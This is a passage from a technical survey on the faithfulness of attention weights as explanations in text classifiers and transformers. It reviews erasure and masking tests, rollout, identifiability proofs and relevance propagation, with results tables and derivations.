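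If every method disagrees with most of the others, a low correlation does not show that attention is the faulty one. Neely and colleagues concluded that researchers should stop using rank correlation to evaluate attention. Their earlier workshop paper, *Order in the Court* (2021), allowed one exception, when the true ranking is available. The 2019 LSTM results are still some evidence against attention, because the alternatives agreed with each other more than with attention. Agreement between methods was also higher on Neely and colleagues' LSTM than on DistilBERT.

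Comparing attention weights can show whether attention ranks words as another method does, and replacing them can show whether the output requires those particular weights. For recurrent text classifiers, the answer to both is usually no, with exceptions such as the Diabetes dataset, where a few words determine the classification. Neither result directly shows which words the model used. Bibal and colleagues consider how to evaluate faithfulness an open question. Jain and Wiegreffe agreed in 2023 that attention in LSTMs can be a faithful explanation under certain conditions, but that no answer fits every case. Identifying gender from pronouns comes closest to a case where the answer is known, and Pruthi and colleagues had to construct that task.

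## Removing attended items and watching the prediction

A more direct way to test an attention weight is to remove the item it belongs to and check whether the prediction changes. Serrano and Smith (2019) ran this test on text classifiers in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, independently of Jain and Wallace and at about the same time. They found that the item with the largest weight usually affects the prediction more than a random one, but that ranking items by weight often fails to identify the ones a decision depends on.

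### Erasure at the attention layer

Serrano and Smith used four datasets. Models sort questions from Yahoo Answers into ten topics, and predict the reviewer's rating for reviews from IMDb, Amazon and Yelp. IMDb has ten possible ratings, and the other two have five each.

Half of Serrano and Smith's models follow Yang and colleagues' hierarchical design, which uses attention to combine words into sentence vectors and then sentence vectors into a document vector. The other half have a single attention layer over all the words. The three versions of each design differ in how far information can travel between positions before the attention layer. One has a recurrent encoder that reads the whole sequence, another has a convolutional encoder that mixes in only the two nearest neighbours on either side, and the third has no encoder. Across the four datasets this gives 24 models, 16 of them with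 an encoder. They tested only the final attention layer of each model.

Serrano and Smith erased an item by setting its weight to zero, rescaling the other weights to sum to 1, and running the classification layer again. In the example "truly dull film", with weights of 0.114, 0.844 and 0.042, erasing "dull" leaves 0.731 for "truly" and 0.269 for "film". The weighted sum changes from (−1.646, 0.156) to (0.269, 1). Without rescaling, it would be (0.042, 0.156), a vector about a tenth as long as the original. They rescaled the weights because such short vectors never occur in training, so the classifier's response to one might be unrepresentative. They were testing explanations, whereas other experiments set the smallest weights to zero to see whether accuracy holds.

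Setting an item's score to minus infinity before the softmax has the same effect. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) does this in every head of a layer in language models to trace how earlier steps of written reasoning affect later ones. The result is approximate because the keys and values at later positions still carry information from the removed step.

The same is true of the hidden states in recurrent classifiers. Erasure therefore tests whether a weight reflects the importance of a hidden state, whereas leave-one-out tests whether it reflects the importance of a word. Serrano and Smith deliberately chose erasure as the lowest standard attention might be expected to meet.

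### Removing one item

For each test document, Serrano and Smith erased the item with the largest attention weight, then separately erased a random other item. They used Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure how much each erasure changed the class probabilities. Erasing the top item had the larger effect in the great majority of documents. Where the random item had the larger effect, the difference was small and the two items' weights were usually close.

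However, even when the top item's weight exceeded the random item's by 0.4, erasing one often had almost the same effect on the prediction as erasing the other. The difference in effect grew only when one item dominated the weights.

They also counted how often each erasure changed the predicted class. The table gives the percentages of test documents for the hierarchical models with a recurrent encoder, where the erased items are sentences.

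| Dataset | Average sentences | Only the top item changes the decision | Only the random item does | Both do | Neither does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Answers | 6.2 | 8.7 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 89.6 |
| IMDb | 16.2 | 12.2 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 84.2 |
| Amazon | 4.3 | 7.6 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 87.1 |
| Yelp | 7.0 | 8.9 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 87.7 |

Erasing the sentence with the highest attention weight changed 9% to 14% of decisions, about two to five times as many as erasing a random sentence. The weights therefore carry information about importance. But in 84% to 90% of documents, neither erasure changed the decision.

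### When several items carry the same evidence

Removing a sentence that the model used can leave its prediction unchanged, because another sentence supports the same prediction. *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP by Recursively Masking* (Madsen, Meade and colleagues, 2021) gives the example "The movie is great. I really liked it." Either sentence is enough to identify the review as positive.

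Suppose a classifier adds up weighted evidence from two sentences. Each has a value of 3 in favour of "positive", and the attention weights are 0.9 and 0.1, so the total is 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 3 = 3. Removing the first sentence raises the second's weight to 1, and the total is still 3. The weight of 0.9 was accurate, because the first sentence supplied 90% of the original total, even though removing that sentence does not change the prediction.

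More generally, if $z_i$ is the evidence at item $i$ and $s = \sum_j \alpha_j z_j$ is the total, erasing item $i$ and renormalising changes the total by

$$\frac{\alpha_i}{1-\alpha_i}\,(s - z_i).$$

Removing an item with a large weight changes the prediction a lot only if the item's evidence differs from the weighted average. This is partly because the remaining weights are renormalised. Without renormalising, the total in the example would fall from 3 to 0.3 and the probability of "positive" from 95% to 57%, although the decision would stay the same.

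An unchanged prediction means that the model did not need the removed item, though it may still have used it. Serrano and Smith thought redundancy probably explained part of their results, since a question about sport may contain several sentences that each reveal the topic. The results still surprised them because their hierarchical models typically weighed ten or fewer sentences.

### Removing items until the decision changes

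Erasing several items together can get around redundancy, because it can remove every copy of the evidence. Serrano and Smith erased items from the top of a ranking downwards until the decision changed. A good ranking should need few removals. Ideally, they would have compared each ranking with the smallest set of items that changes the decision, but finding that set means trying every combination, and a document of 16 sentences already has 65,535. They compared four rankings instead:

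- by attention weight
- by gradient, meaning how fast the probability of the predicted class rises as the item's attention weight increases
- by the product of the weight and this gradient
- at random

They left out documents whose decision did not change even when every item was gone.

In the models with an encoder, ranking by attention weight often did better than random order but much worse than the two rankings that used gradients. In 10 of the 16 models, the gradient ranking found a smaller set than the attention ranking for more than half of the test documents. In all 16, it found the smaller set at least 1.6 times as often as the attention ranking did. Ranking by the product of gradient and weight usually did slightly better than ranking by the gradient alone.

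The test favors gradients, because a gradient with respect to a weight estimates the effect of changing that weight, and erasing a weight changes it. But the conclusion about attention holds even if gradients don't measure importance correctly, because finding any smaller set of items whose removal changes the prediction shows that the attention ranking missed the smallest one.

Serrano's doctoral dissertation, *Experiment Design for Hypotheses About How NLP Models Work* (2024), argues that the rankings differed among more than just the items with tiny weights, which a reader of a heat map would ignore anyway. When she and Smith counted the total attention weight they had removed instead of the number of items, a clear difference remained. For most models, the gradient-based rankings removed less total weight before the decision changed, often by 0.25 or more.

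Attention did better at picking a single item. In 14 of the 24 models, erasing the item with the highest attention weight changed more decisions than erasing the item with the highest gradient. Erasing the item with the highest product of the two changed more decisions than erasing attention's top item in all 24. A large weight therefore reasonably indicates one important hidden state, but the order of the items below it is much less reliable.

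The number of items that had to be removed to change a decision depended heavily on the encoder. In models with a recurrent encoder and one attention layer over all the words, removing a large share of the hidden states often left the decision unchanged, even in texts of hundreds of words. Decisions changed after far fewer removals with the convolutional encoder, and after fewer still with no encoder. Without an encoder, ranking items by attention worked about as well as ranking them by gradients, or better. These results fit the pattern in Jain and Wallace's correlations and support the view that recurrent networks spread the evidence from a few words over many positions. They also limit the value of any ranking for recurrent models, because a person can hardly use a list of several hundred necessary items as an explanation.

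### Items that push against the prediction

Attention weights are never negative, so a ranking by weight can place strong evidence for a decision next to strong evidence against it. Erasing the evidence against the decision makes the model more confident and delays the change in its decision. The gradient ranking avoids this problem because gradients have a sign, so items that oppose the decision rank last.

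*Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a Yelp review that mentions both "good service" and "horrible garbage". The model predicted a negative rating, so "good service" counted against the prediction. A positive attention weight cannot show that.

To measure how often this misleads, Liu and colleagues took the item $x^*$ to which an explanation gives the largest weight, ignoring its sign, and removed it from the input $x$. They then computed the fall in the probability of the predicted class $\hat{y}$:

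$$\Delta C = f(x)_{\hat{y}} - f(x \setminus x^*)_{\hat{y}}$$

A faithfulness violation occurs when $\Delta C$ and the explanation's weight have opposite signs. For attention, this happens whenever removing the top item makes the model more confident. Liu and colleagues removed items in three ways and averaged the results: cutting the item from the input, setting its attention weight to zero, and replacing it with a blank token (or a vector of zeros, for part of an image). The experiments covered nine explanation methods and nine datasets. The table gives the average violation rates for some of the methods.

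| Explanation | Other attention models | Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 42.5% | 46.8% |
| Attention weights | 30.9% | 45.4% |
| Attention × length of the value vector | 24.4% | 42.3% |
| Integrated Gradients | 9.5% | 41.9% |
| Attention × gradient | 6.9% | 28.7% |

In the two transformers, attention weights hardly did better than random ones. But both transformers answer questions about images, and the weights came only from the last attention layer, so this result may not hold for language models or other layers.

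Liu and colleagues attributed the high violation rates to the missing sign, but their own breakdown suggests that this explains only about half of the problem. On Yelp, attention weights had a violation rate of 31%. Multiplying them by only the sign of the gradient, which leaves the same item at the top, lowered the rate to 16%. Multiplying them by only the size of the gradient lowered it to 15%, although every weight was still positive, and using both lowered it to 2%. Raw attention therefore often gave the highest weight to a poor item, as well as failing to show the direction of the item's effect.

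The test records only whether confidence rises or falls, so a rise of 0.01 percentage points counts as much as a rise of 30. If the top item has almost no effect, perhaps because other items repeat its evidence, the direction is close to random. A violation rate of 45% therefore does not show that nearly half of the top items were strong evidence against the prediction.

### Inputs unlike anything in training

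All removal tests assume that a model's response to an altered input shows how it processed the original. If a model was trained on complete sentences, blanking out a sentence's main words creates an unusual input, and the prediction may change as much for that reason as because of the missing information. Renormalising keeps the weighted sum from shrinking, but a document vector made from only the least attended sentences is still unusual. Liu and colleagues averaged over three kinds of removal, which makes the result depend less on any one of them, but all three may produce inputs unlike those the model was trained on.

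One remedy is to retrain the model on the altered inputs. Madsen and colleagues masked the 10% of words that a method ranked highest in each text, retrained the classifier on the masked texts, recomputed the ranking with the new classifier, and masked the next 10%. They continued until no words were left and compared the drop in performance with the drop from masking random words. Recomputing the ranking also addresses redundancy. Once "great" is masked, the new classifier has to rely on "liked", and a faithful method should now rank that word highly.

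They scored each method from the area between the two performance curves. A score of 0 means the method did no better than random masking, and 100% would mean that the first masking step caused the full possible drop in performance. On LSTM classifiers and datasets from Jain and Wallace's study, attention's scores varied widely.

| Dataset | Attention | Gradient | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
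| Anemia | 7.6% | 1.0% | 4.9% |
| SST | 15.7% | 7.6% | 37.8% |
| IMDb | 29.8% | 3.1% | 32.5% |
| SNLI | 36.5% | 18.7% | −13.9% |
| Diabetes | 66.5% | 57.4% | 11.4% |
| bAbI task 2 | 75.4% | 66.3% | 34.6% |

Madsen and colleagues concluded that attention can be faithful, depending on the task, and that it was among the best methods on every dataset except SST. This is some of the strongest evidence in favour of attention in recurrent classifiers. However, each retrained classifier is a new model, so the scores describe how attention behaves in a type of model on a given task and cannot show whether one classifier's heat map is accurate. Repeated retraining is also impractical for large language models.

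### Removal tests on large language models

In 2024, Serrano described the results of later research on attention, including work on transformers, as similarly mixed. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, ranked tokens (words or pieces of words) separately in every layer and head of four language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They set the value vectors of the highest-ranked tokens to zero and measured the rise in perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well. They also removed the lowest-ranked tokens, which should do little harm.

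Raw attention weights gave the worst of the four rankings that Cunningham and Muça Cirone compared. Accounting for the length of the value vectors improved the ranking, and accounting for both their length and direction improved it most. They did not remove attention sinks, positions such as the first token that draw large weights but contribute little to the output. Removing these would have put attention at a further disadvantage. However, their best measure had an advantage because it calculates each token's share of the sum that the test alters. They also did not renormalise, so removal could shrink the output in the way Serrano and Smith had tried to avoid.

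*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) addressed another source of error, the amount of text that remains after removal. Some earlier tests keep each token with a probability equal to its importance score and replace the other tokens' vectors with zeros, so a method that gives high scores to everything keeps more of the text. On IMDb reviews, random scores kept an average of 80 words and attention weights kept 17. Random scores also scored better, 0.132 against 0.052, in a test of whether the kept words are enough to preserve the model's output.

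To make the comparison fair, Huang and Chan raise all of a method's scores $s_1, \dots, s_m$ to a power $\gamma$, chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share $\pi$ of the tokens:

$$\frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\gamma} = \pi$$

They repeat the test for values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95 and average the results. Sufficiency measures how well the model's next-token probabilities are preserved when the important tokens tend to be kept. Comprehensiveness measures how much they change when the important tokens tend to be removed. Higher scores are better on both measures. The table shows averages over five datasets, for two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and one with 70 billion. The attention weights came from the last layer.

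| Scores from | Sufficiency, smaller models | Sufficiency, 70 billion | Comprehensiveness, smaller models | Comprehensiveness, 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.493 and 0.461 | 0.619 | 0.768 and 0.507 | 0.416 |
| Random | 0.427 and 0.365 | 0.510 | 0.779 and 0.499 | 0.377 |
| Best method | 0.505 and 0.467 | 0.619 (attention) | 0.919 and 0.520 | 0.420 |

Attention was close to the best method for sufficiency on the smaller models and was the best on the largest. Its comprehensiveness was about the same as that of random scores on the smaller models. The score of 0.768, just below random, is mostly due to BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage. On the other four datasets, attention averaged 0.567 and random scores averaged 0.502. Huang and Chan's own method, which combines attention-based scores with gradients, had the best comprehensiveness on all three models.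 They chose the number of layers it used based on what worked best for each dataset and model, an advantage raw attention did not have.

The ranking of methods also depended on how information was removed. Huang and Chan found that attention was the best method on the Mistral model when they deleted tokens in order of importance and counted changed decisions. But when they instead removed information from the tokens and kept the attention weights from the original input fixed, several other methods consistently beat attention. They took this as a sign that some heavily attended words have little effect on the output.

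Controlling the amount of text makes the methods comparable, but Huang and Chan acknowledge that text with zeroed vectors may still differ from anything a model naturally encounters. In their tests, the methods outperformed random scores only when the expected share of kept tokens was above about half. Huang and Chan could not tell whether the methods rank the top tokens badly or the models need more context to do the task.

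### A definition that depends on training

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, made familiarity part of the definition of faithfulness. They call an explanation method faithful for a given model, a given set of interventions and a given margin of error if it meets two conditions:

- Agreement: the method's scores predict the effects of the interventions to within the margin of error.
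- Validity: training prepared the model for the altered states that the interventions produce.

Replacing words with zeros, random words or arbitrary masks usually fails the second condition, because an ordinary model has to extrapolate to inputs unlike its training data. The paper proposes including the removals in training. Its language model, Steerling-8B, learns by reconstructing texts in which random tokens are masked. Masked tokens are therefore normal inputs for the model, so the change in its output when a token is masked is a meaningful measure of that token's effect.

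By this standard, erasing items in an ordinary classifier cannot establish whether attention is faithful. Attention weights are also not yet in a form that can be tested. A weight of 0.844 gives an item's share of a sum, but the definition requires a prediction of how much the output will change without that item. The weights would have to be converted into such predictions before anyone could test them for agreement.

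Training with masks does not solve the problem of redundancy. A model trained on masked text will still classify "The movie is great. I really liked it." as positive when only one of the sentences is hidden. Each sentence would therefore appear to have almost no effect, and adding the two effects would wrongly predict that hiding both sentences also has almost no effect. The agreement condition exposes this error only if the interventions include hiding both sentences at once.

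## Why a weight and an input's influence can differ: the mathematics

An attention weight is one factor in a longer calculation. The network multiplies it by a vector that may be long or short and may already combine information from several words, and later layers can cancel the result or leave it unused.

### Large weights on short vectors

In a transformer head, each value vector passes through one more learned matrix before it joins the rest of the network. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, wrote the head's output at position $i$ so that this step is visible:

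$$y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, f(x_j), \qquad f(x) = (xW^V + b^V)\,W^O$$

Here $x_j$ is the hidden state at position $j$, $W^V$ and $b^V$ turn it into a value vector, and $W^O$ is the head's part of the output matrix. Position $j$ therefore contributes a vector of length $\alpha_{ij}\,\lVert f(x_j)\rVert$. Kobayashi and colleagues proposed using this length instead of the weight alone. A large weight on a very short vector adds almost nothing. The reverse happened in one of Pruthi and colleagues' gender classifiers, which gave pronouns tiny weights but very long vectors.

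They measured both the weights and the lengths of $f(x)$ in BERT, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, on 992 passages from Wikipedia. Within a head, the length of $f(x)$ typically varied by only about 22% around its mean, but for some tokens this variation partly offset the weights. BERT's input has a separator token after each paragraph, which often receives very large weights. The separator's vector tended to be shorter when its weight was larger (rank correlation −0.69), so it contributed little. The correlation was −0.25 for commas and full stops and only −0.06 for ordinary words.

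Clark and colleagues suggested in 2019 that a BERT head puts its weight on the separator when there is no useful information for it to collect, and found that changing those weights hardly affected BERT's predictions. The separator's short vectors explain why, since a large weight on a short vector adds little to the head's output. Attention sinks in large language models are the main practical case of this effect.

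Common words also had short vectors. A word's frequency rank had a correlation of 0.75 with its vector length but only 0.06 with its attention weight. A heat map of BERT's weights therefore shows little of the difference in how much common and rare words contribute.

Correcting for vector length is still not enough, because each contribution also has a direction. Two long vectors that point in opposite directions cancel, and a long vector has no effect if the next layer does not respond to its direction. This fits Cunningham and Muça Cirone's removal tests, in which accounting for length improved the ranking of tokens and accounting for direction improved it further.

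### Hidden states that already mix words

Suppose a two-layer model reads two words with vectors $x_1$ and $x_2$. Layer 1 leaves position 1 unchanged and builds the state at position 2 from 0.8 of word 1 and 0.2 of word 2. Layer 2 then puts a weight of 0.9 on position 2 and 0.1 on position 1. If the value vectors equal the hidden states and there are no other connections, the output is

$$0.1\,x_1 + 0.9\,(0.8\,x_1 + 0.2\,x_2) = 0.82\,x_1 + 0.18\,x_2.$$

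A heat map of layer 2 highlights word 2, but 82% of the output comes from word 1. The weights in both layers are correct for positions, but the heat map wrongly labels the weight for position 2 as the weight for word 2.

Real transformers also have residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output. This helps each position retain information about its own word. In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) used gradients to estimate how much each input word contributed to each hidden state in BERT. After one layer, a word's median contribution to the hidden state at its own position was 30.6%. This fell to 14.4% at layer 6 and 10.7% at layer 12. In the last two layers, a different word was the largest contributor at 30% of positions.

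Even after this mixing, a learned linear map could still identify the correct input word from the last layer's hidden states 93% of the time. Labelling a late hidden state with the word at its position therefore has some basis, but the label leaves out most of what went into the state.

The usual correction is attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, introduced. It multiplies the weights along every path from an input word to a later position and adds up the paths. In matrix form,

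$$\tilde{A}^{(l)} = A^{(l)}\,\tilde{A}^{(l-1)}, \qquad A^{(l)} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,W^{(l)} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,I,$$

where $W^{(l)}$ holds the attention weights of layer $l$, averaged over heads, and $\tilde{A}^{(1)} = A^{(1)}$. The identity matrix $I$ stands for the residual connection, which rollout assumes to carry half of the information.

That assumption can reverse the ranking of the inputs. Without the residual term, rollout gives the correct shares for the example, 0.82 for word 1 and 0.18 for word 2. With the residual term, and with the output read at position 2, the shares become 0.43 and 0.57. In a real model, the true split depends on the lengths of the vectors being added, which rollout does not use.

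Abnar and Zuidema also proposed attention flow, which treats each weight as the capacity of a pipe and computes how much could flow from each word to the output. It is much slower than rollout on long texts, because its running time grows with the fourth power of the text's length rather than the square.

They tested both methods on a six-layer transformer that reads a sentence up to its verb and predicts whether the verb is singular or plural. They compared the results with gradients and with a version of leave-one-out that replaces each word with a placeholder. They repeated the gradient comparison on a DistilBERT model trained to classify sentiment. The table gives Spearman correlations for the last layer, another measure of rank agreement that ranges from −1 to 1.

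| Measure | Leave-one-out, verb task | Gradients, verb task | Gradients, DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw weights | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| Rollout | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.13 |
| Flow | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.14 |

On the verb task, raw attention weights in the first layer had a correlation of 0.69 with leave-one-out, nearly as high as rollout's in the top layer. In the third layer, the correlation for raw weights was −0.11. Mixing would produce this drop, since first-layer weights apply to vectors that each represent one word. On DistilBERT, however, no measure agreed with gradients to any useful extent.

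Rollout also works poorly on models that generate text. Abnar and Zuidema warned that such models mask later words, which biases rollout towards the beginning of the input. *AtMan* (2023) adapted rollout to generative models and compared it with its own method, which alters attention and records the change in output. On SQuAD, a question-answering dataset, rollout's mean average precision was 23.1, against 73.7 for the new method. The comparison was not independent, but the gap is large. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) still uses rollout, but interprets it only as a description of propagation through attention, not of how the hidden states evolve.

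### Different weights with the same output

A head can produce exactly the same output from different attention weights. Suppose three positions have values 0, 1 and 2. Weights of (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) both give an output of 1, but a heat map of the weights would highlight the middle position only in the first case.

Brunner and colleagues proved when this must happen. Let $T$ be the matrix whose rows are the transformed vectors $f(x_j)$ without the constant term, for a text of $d_s$ tokens and value vectors of $d_v$ entries. The rank of $T$ is at most $d_v$. If $d_s > d_v$, some non-zero row vector $\tilde{a}$ satisfies $\tilde{a}T = 0$, and adding it to the weights leaves the output unchanged:

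$$(a + \tilde{a})\,T = aT$$

If the new weights must also sum to 1, the entries of $\tilde{a}$ must sum to 0. This extra condition changes the requirement to $d_s > d_v + 1$. The new weights also can't be negative, but softmax weights are all positive, so a small enough multiple of $\tilde{a}$ always works. How far the weights can change depends on their original values, and when nearly all the weight is on one position, they may be able to change only slightly. In the example, if all the weight were on the position with value 0, no other weights would give the same output.

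The value vectors in BERT's attention heads have 64 entries, so for any text of 66 tokens or more, there are other sets of attention weights that produce the same output. Shorter texts can also have such alternatives if some of the value vectors are combinations of others.

To remove the ambiguity, Brunner and colleagues subtracted the part of the weights that has no effect on the output and called the remainder effective attention. Both sets of weights in the example become (0, 0.2, 0.4). These numbers no longer sum to 1, and in other cases some are negative. Naim and Asher's efficient attention, described earlier, revises this method so that the results are proportions again.

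Raw and effective attention are the same in BERT for texts shorter than 64 tokens, and their correlation falls as texts get longer. The large weights on the separator in the middle layers disappear in effective attention. Kobayashi and colleagues also concluded from vector lengths that these weights overstate the separator's influence, which makes the conclusion more convincing.

The proof takes the value vectors as given and does not show that the head could have computed the alternative weights. In *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021) pointed out that the scores are products of queries and keys with $d_k$ entries each, so the matrix of scores has a rank of at most $d_k$. They sampled IMDb reviews of 66 to 128 tokens and built 1,000 random sets of alternative weights for each. Every set required a score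 matrix whose rank exceeded the limit of 64, so the head could not have produced any of them.

This is a mathematical version of Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection that attention weights are not free parameters. It makes alternative weights less relevant to how a model behaves, but does not rule them out, because a random search can miss alternatives that a head could produce. Bhardwaj and colleagues still considered the weights too likely to be non-unique to use for interpretation.

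They also built a transformer with value vectors of 512 entries, and the weights in its first head stayed unique up to about 380 tokens. With keys of 64 entries, its accuracy on IMDb was 87.7%, compared with 80.3% for the ordinary design, so unique weights don't have to reduce accuracy. But making the weights unique doesn't solve the problems caused by short vectors or mixed hidden states.

### When training gives informative words high scores

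These problems concern how to read weights that a model already has. Sun and Lu (2020), in *Understanding Attention for Text Classification*, examined whether training gives informative words high attention scores. Their classifier applies attention directly to word vectors, which haven't been mixed with one another beforehand. A word with vector $e$ has the attention score $a_e = e \cdot V/\lambda$, where $V$ is a learned query and $\lambda$ is a fixed scaling factor. It also has a polarity $e \cdot W$, which pushes the prediction towards the positive or negative class.

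They assumed that each word occurs mainly in positive texts, mainly in negative texts, or equally in both, and that the two classes are balanced and symmetric. Treating training as a continuous process, they found that a word's score changes at the rate

$$\frac{da_e}{d\tau} = \frac{1}{m\lambda^2}\Big[\lambda\,(V \cdot W)\,\pi_e + \lVert V\rVert^2 \rho_e + F_e\Big],$$

where $m$ is the number of training texts. Near the end of training, $\rho_e$ is positive for any word linked to a label, $F_e$ is positive or zero, and both are close to zero for neutral words. These terms raise the scores of informative words. The term with $\pi_e$ behaves differently, because $\pi_e$ is positive for positive words and negative for negative ones. If $\lambda\,(V \cdot W)$ is large, this term pushes the two groups in opposite directions, and one group can end up below the neutral words.

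Experiments agreed with the analysis. With vectors of 100 entries and the usual scaling factor of $\sqrt{100} = 10$, words linked to a label generally had higher scores than neutral words. With a factor of 100 on SST, positive words scored lower than neutral words. Accuracy hardly changed, at 81.2% compared with 82.2%, because a large factor makes all the weights nearly equal, so the classifier relies on average polarity. The scaling factor can therefore change whether a heat map highlights the words linked to a label, with little effect on accuracy.

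Sun and Lu recommend looking at scores rather than weights, because a word's weight depends on how its score compares with those of the other words in the text. In the text "is this progress", all the scores were negative, but "progress" received most of the weight because its score was the highest. Their analysis describes tendencies under idealised conditions and does not guarantee a high score for any particular word.

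### Attention, gradients and LIME in one formula

Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, derived what different explanation methods compute for the same small model. It has one layer of attention heads followed by a linear layer, with no residual connections. For a single head, the gradient of the output $f$ with respect to the word vector $e_t$ is exactly

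$$\nabla_{e_t} f = \alpha_t\Big[W_v^{\top} W_\ell^{\top} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}\, W_\ell\Big(v_t - \sum_s \alpha_s v_s\Big) W_k^{\top} q\Big].$$

The matrices $W_v$ and $W_k$ produce the values and keys, $W_\ell$ is the final linear layer, $q$ is the query and $d$ is the number of entries in a key. Changing the word affects the output in two ways. It changes the word's value vector, which gives the term $W_v^{\top} W_\ell^{\top}$. It also changes the word's score, which shifts weight towards or away from the word. This shift affects the output only if the word's value $v_t$ differs from the current weighted average of the values.

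Because $\alpha_t$ multiplies the whole expression, attention and gradients correlate to some extent in such a model. But the attention weight doesn't reflect the size or sign of the expression in brackets, both of which can vary.

LIME replaces random sets of words with a placeholder and fits a linear model to the resulting outputs. For long documents in which every word is different and the vectors and scores stay within fixed bounds, its coefficient for the word at position $t$ is approximately

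$$\beta_t \approx \tfrac{3}{2}\, W_\ell\,\big(\alpha_t v_t - \alpha_{h,t} v_{h,t}\big),$$

where $h$ marks the placeholder. LIME thus compares a word's contribution with that of the placeholder at the same position. If the final layer ignores the word's value vector, so that $W_\ell v_t = 0$, the word's own part vanishes however large its weight is. The formula closely matched LIME's actual output on a review of 99 tokens, even though some words occurred more than once.

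The paper illustrates the difference with the sentence "attention based explanations are popular but questionable". The largest attention weight was on "popular", but neither LIME nor any of the gradient methods ranked that word highest. All the methods rated "questionable" as important, but only LIME and one gradient method showed that it counted against a positive prediction.

Lopardo et al. concluded that gradients and LIME give more useful information than attention weights. The formulas support this for their model, because both methods account for the final layer. The result does not show that either method is faithful in a deep transformer, where approximation errors could accumulate across layers. LIME's formula also shows that its explanation depends on the choice of placeholder.

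### Bracket languages and the limits of inspecting single parts

In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) used a task simple enough that they could describe every good solution. The models learned strings of balanced brackets, in which "[()]" is valid and "([)]" is not. A person would predict the next closing bracket by finding the most recent unmatched opening bracket. An attention head that does the same puts its weight on that bracket, and earlier researchers had found heads with this pattern.

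Wen and colleagues analysed two-layer transformers whose first layer passes on only each bracket's type and nesting depth. They proved that such a model can predict optimally at every length only if the vectors contributed by an opening bracket and its closing partner cancel out in the second layer's weighted sum. Otherwise, the remainders from thousands of matched pairs would outweigh the information about the unmatched bracket. The proof assumes that each bracket makes a non-zero contribution. Wen and colleagues also showed that this balance condition is sufficient when the first layer's vectors are suitably independent and the network after the attention step is large enough.

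Many attention patterns satisfy this condition, including equal weights on every bracket. With equal weights, the matched pairs cancel, so the sum contains only the unmatched brackets, and the network that follows identifies the deepest one. The model performs the task perfectly, but a heat map of its weights does not show how. Multiplying the weights by vector lengths would not show it either, because each bracket in a matched pair makes a non-zero contribution, and the two cancel only when added.

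Ordinary training also produced varied attention patterns. Wen and colleagues trained two-layer models with one head per layer from 40 random starting points, and all reached at least 97% accuracy. For each pair of models, they summed the squared differences between attention weights. On one test string, this sum averaged 2.20, compared with 2.85 for random patterns. The average fell to 0.24 when they fixed the first layer to pass on only type and depth, so the design of the rest of the network strongly affects how consistent attention is.

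They proved a similar result for the learned weight matrices. A sufficiently large transformer with random parameters can closely approximate any smaller transformer if some of its parameters are set to zero. For any single matrix in the large network, one can almost always produce two models that behave differently but have the same version of that matrix, so inspecting it alone could not distinguish them.

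These theorems show that methods that examine one component in isolation can fail, but not that they usually do. Interpretable patterns can still occur, and Wen and colleagues note that their results do not contradict work that traces how a particular model's components operate together.

### Gradients and relevance across layers

Several methods try to correct more than one of these problems at once. In *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2021), Chefer, Gur and Wolf multiply a relevance value for each attention link by the gradient of the output with respect to that link's weight. They keep only the positive results, average them over heads and combine the layers by matrix multiplication, much as rollout does. Unlike rollout, the method produces a relevance map specific to the predicted class, because it uses the gradient. In Liu and colleagues' removal test, attention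 multiplied by gradients did much better than attention alone, which gives some support for using gradients this way.

The relevance values come from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP starts with the model's output score and works backwards, dividing the score among the inputs of each layer while keeping the total constant. It therefore accounts for value vectors and the networks between attention layers. It needs one backward pass, whereas leave-one-out needs a separate run for every word.

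You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, identified two places where it goes wrong. One is multiplication. AttnLRP, a recent version for transformers, divides relevance equally between two quantities that the network multiplies together, such as an attention weight and a value. For the product $2 \times 3 \times 4 = 24$, the result depends on the order of multiplication:

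| Method | Share of 2 | Share of 3 | Share of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, computed as (2 × 3) × 4 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| LRP, computed as 2 × (3 × 4) | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Leave-one-out | 24 | 24 | 24 |

The two calculations compute the same function, so an explanation of the function should be the same for both. Leave-one-out gives each of the three numbers a score of 24, because setting any of them to zero makes the product zero. These scores add up to 72, so no method that divides up a total of 24 can match them exactly. An equal split of 8 each would still rank the three numbers equally.

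Softmax is the other problem, because AttnLRP approximates it by a straight line around the current scores. When the scores are large but similar, the weights look almost equal, and the approximation gives little indication of what would happen if a word were missing.

An older version, CP-LRP, avoids this step by treating the attention weights as constants and passing all relevance through the value vectors. In BERT classifiers for SST and IMDb, CP-LRP agreed more closely with leave-one-out than AttnLRP did. Treating the weights as constants helped most in the middle and late layers, while AttnLRP's rule could be better in the early ones. AttnLRP did better in tests that insert or delete words in order of importance. Leave-one-out is an imperfect standard because it gives low scores to redundant evidence.

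### Changing the model instead of the measure

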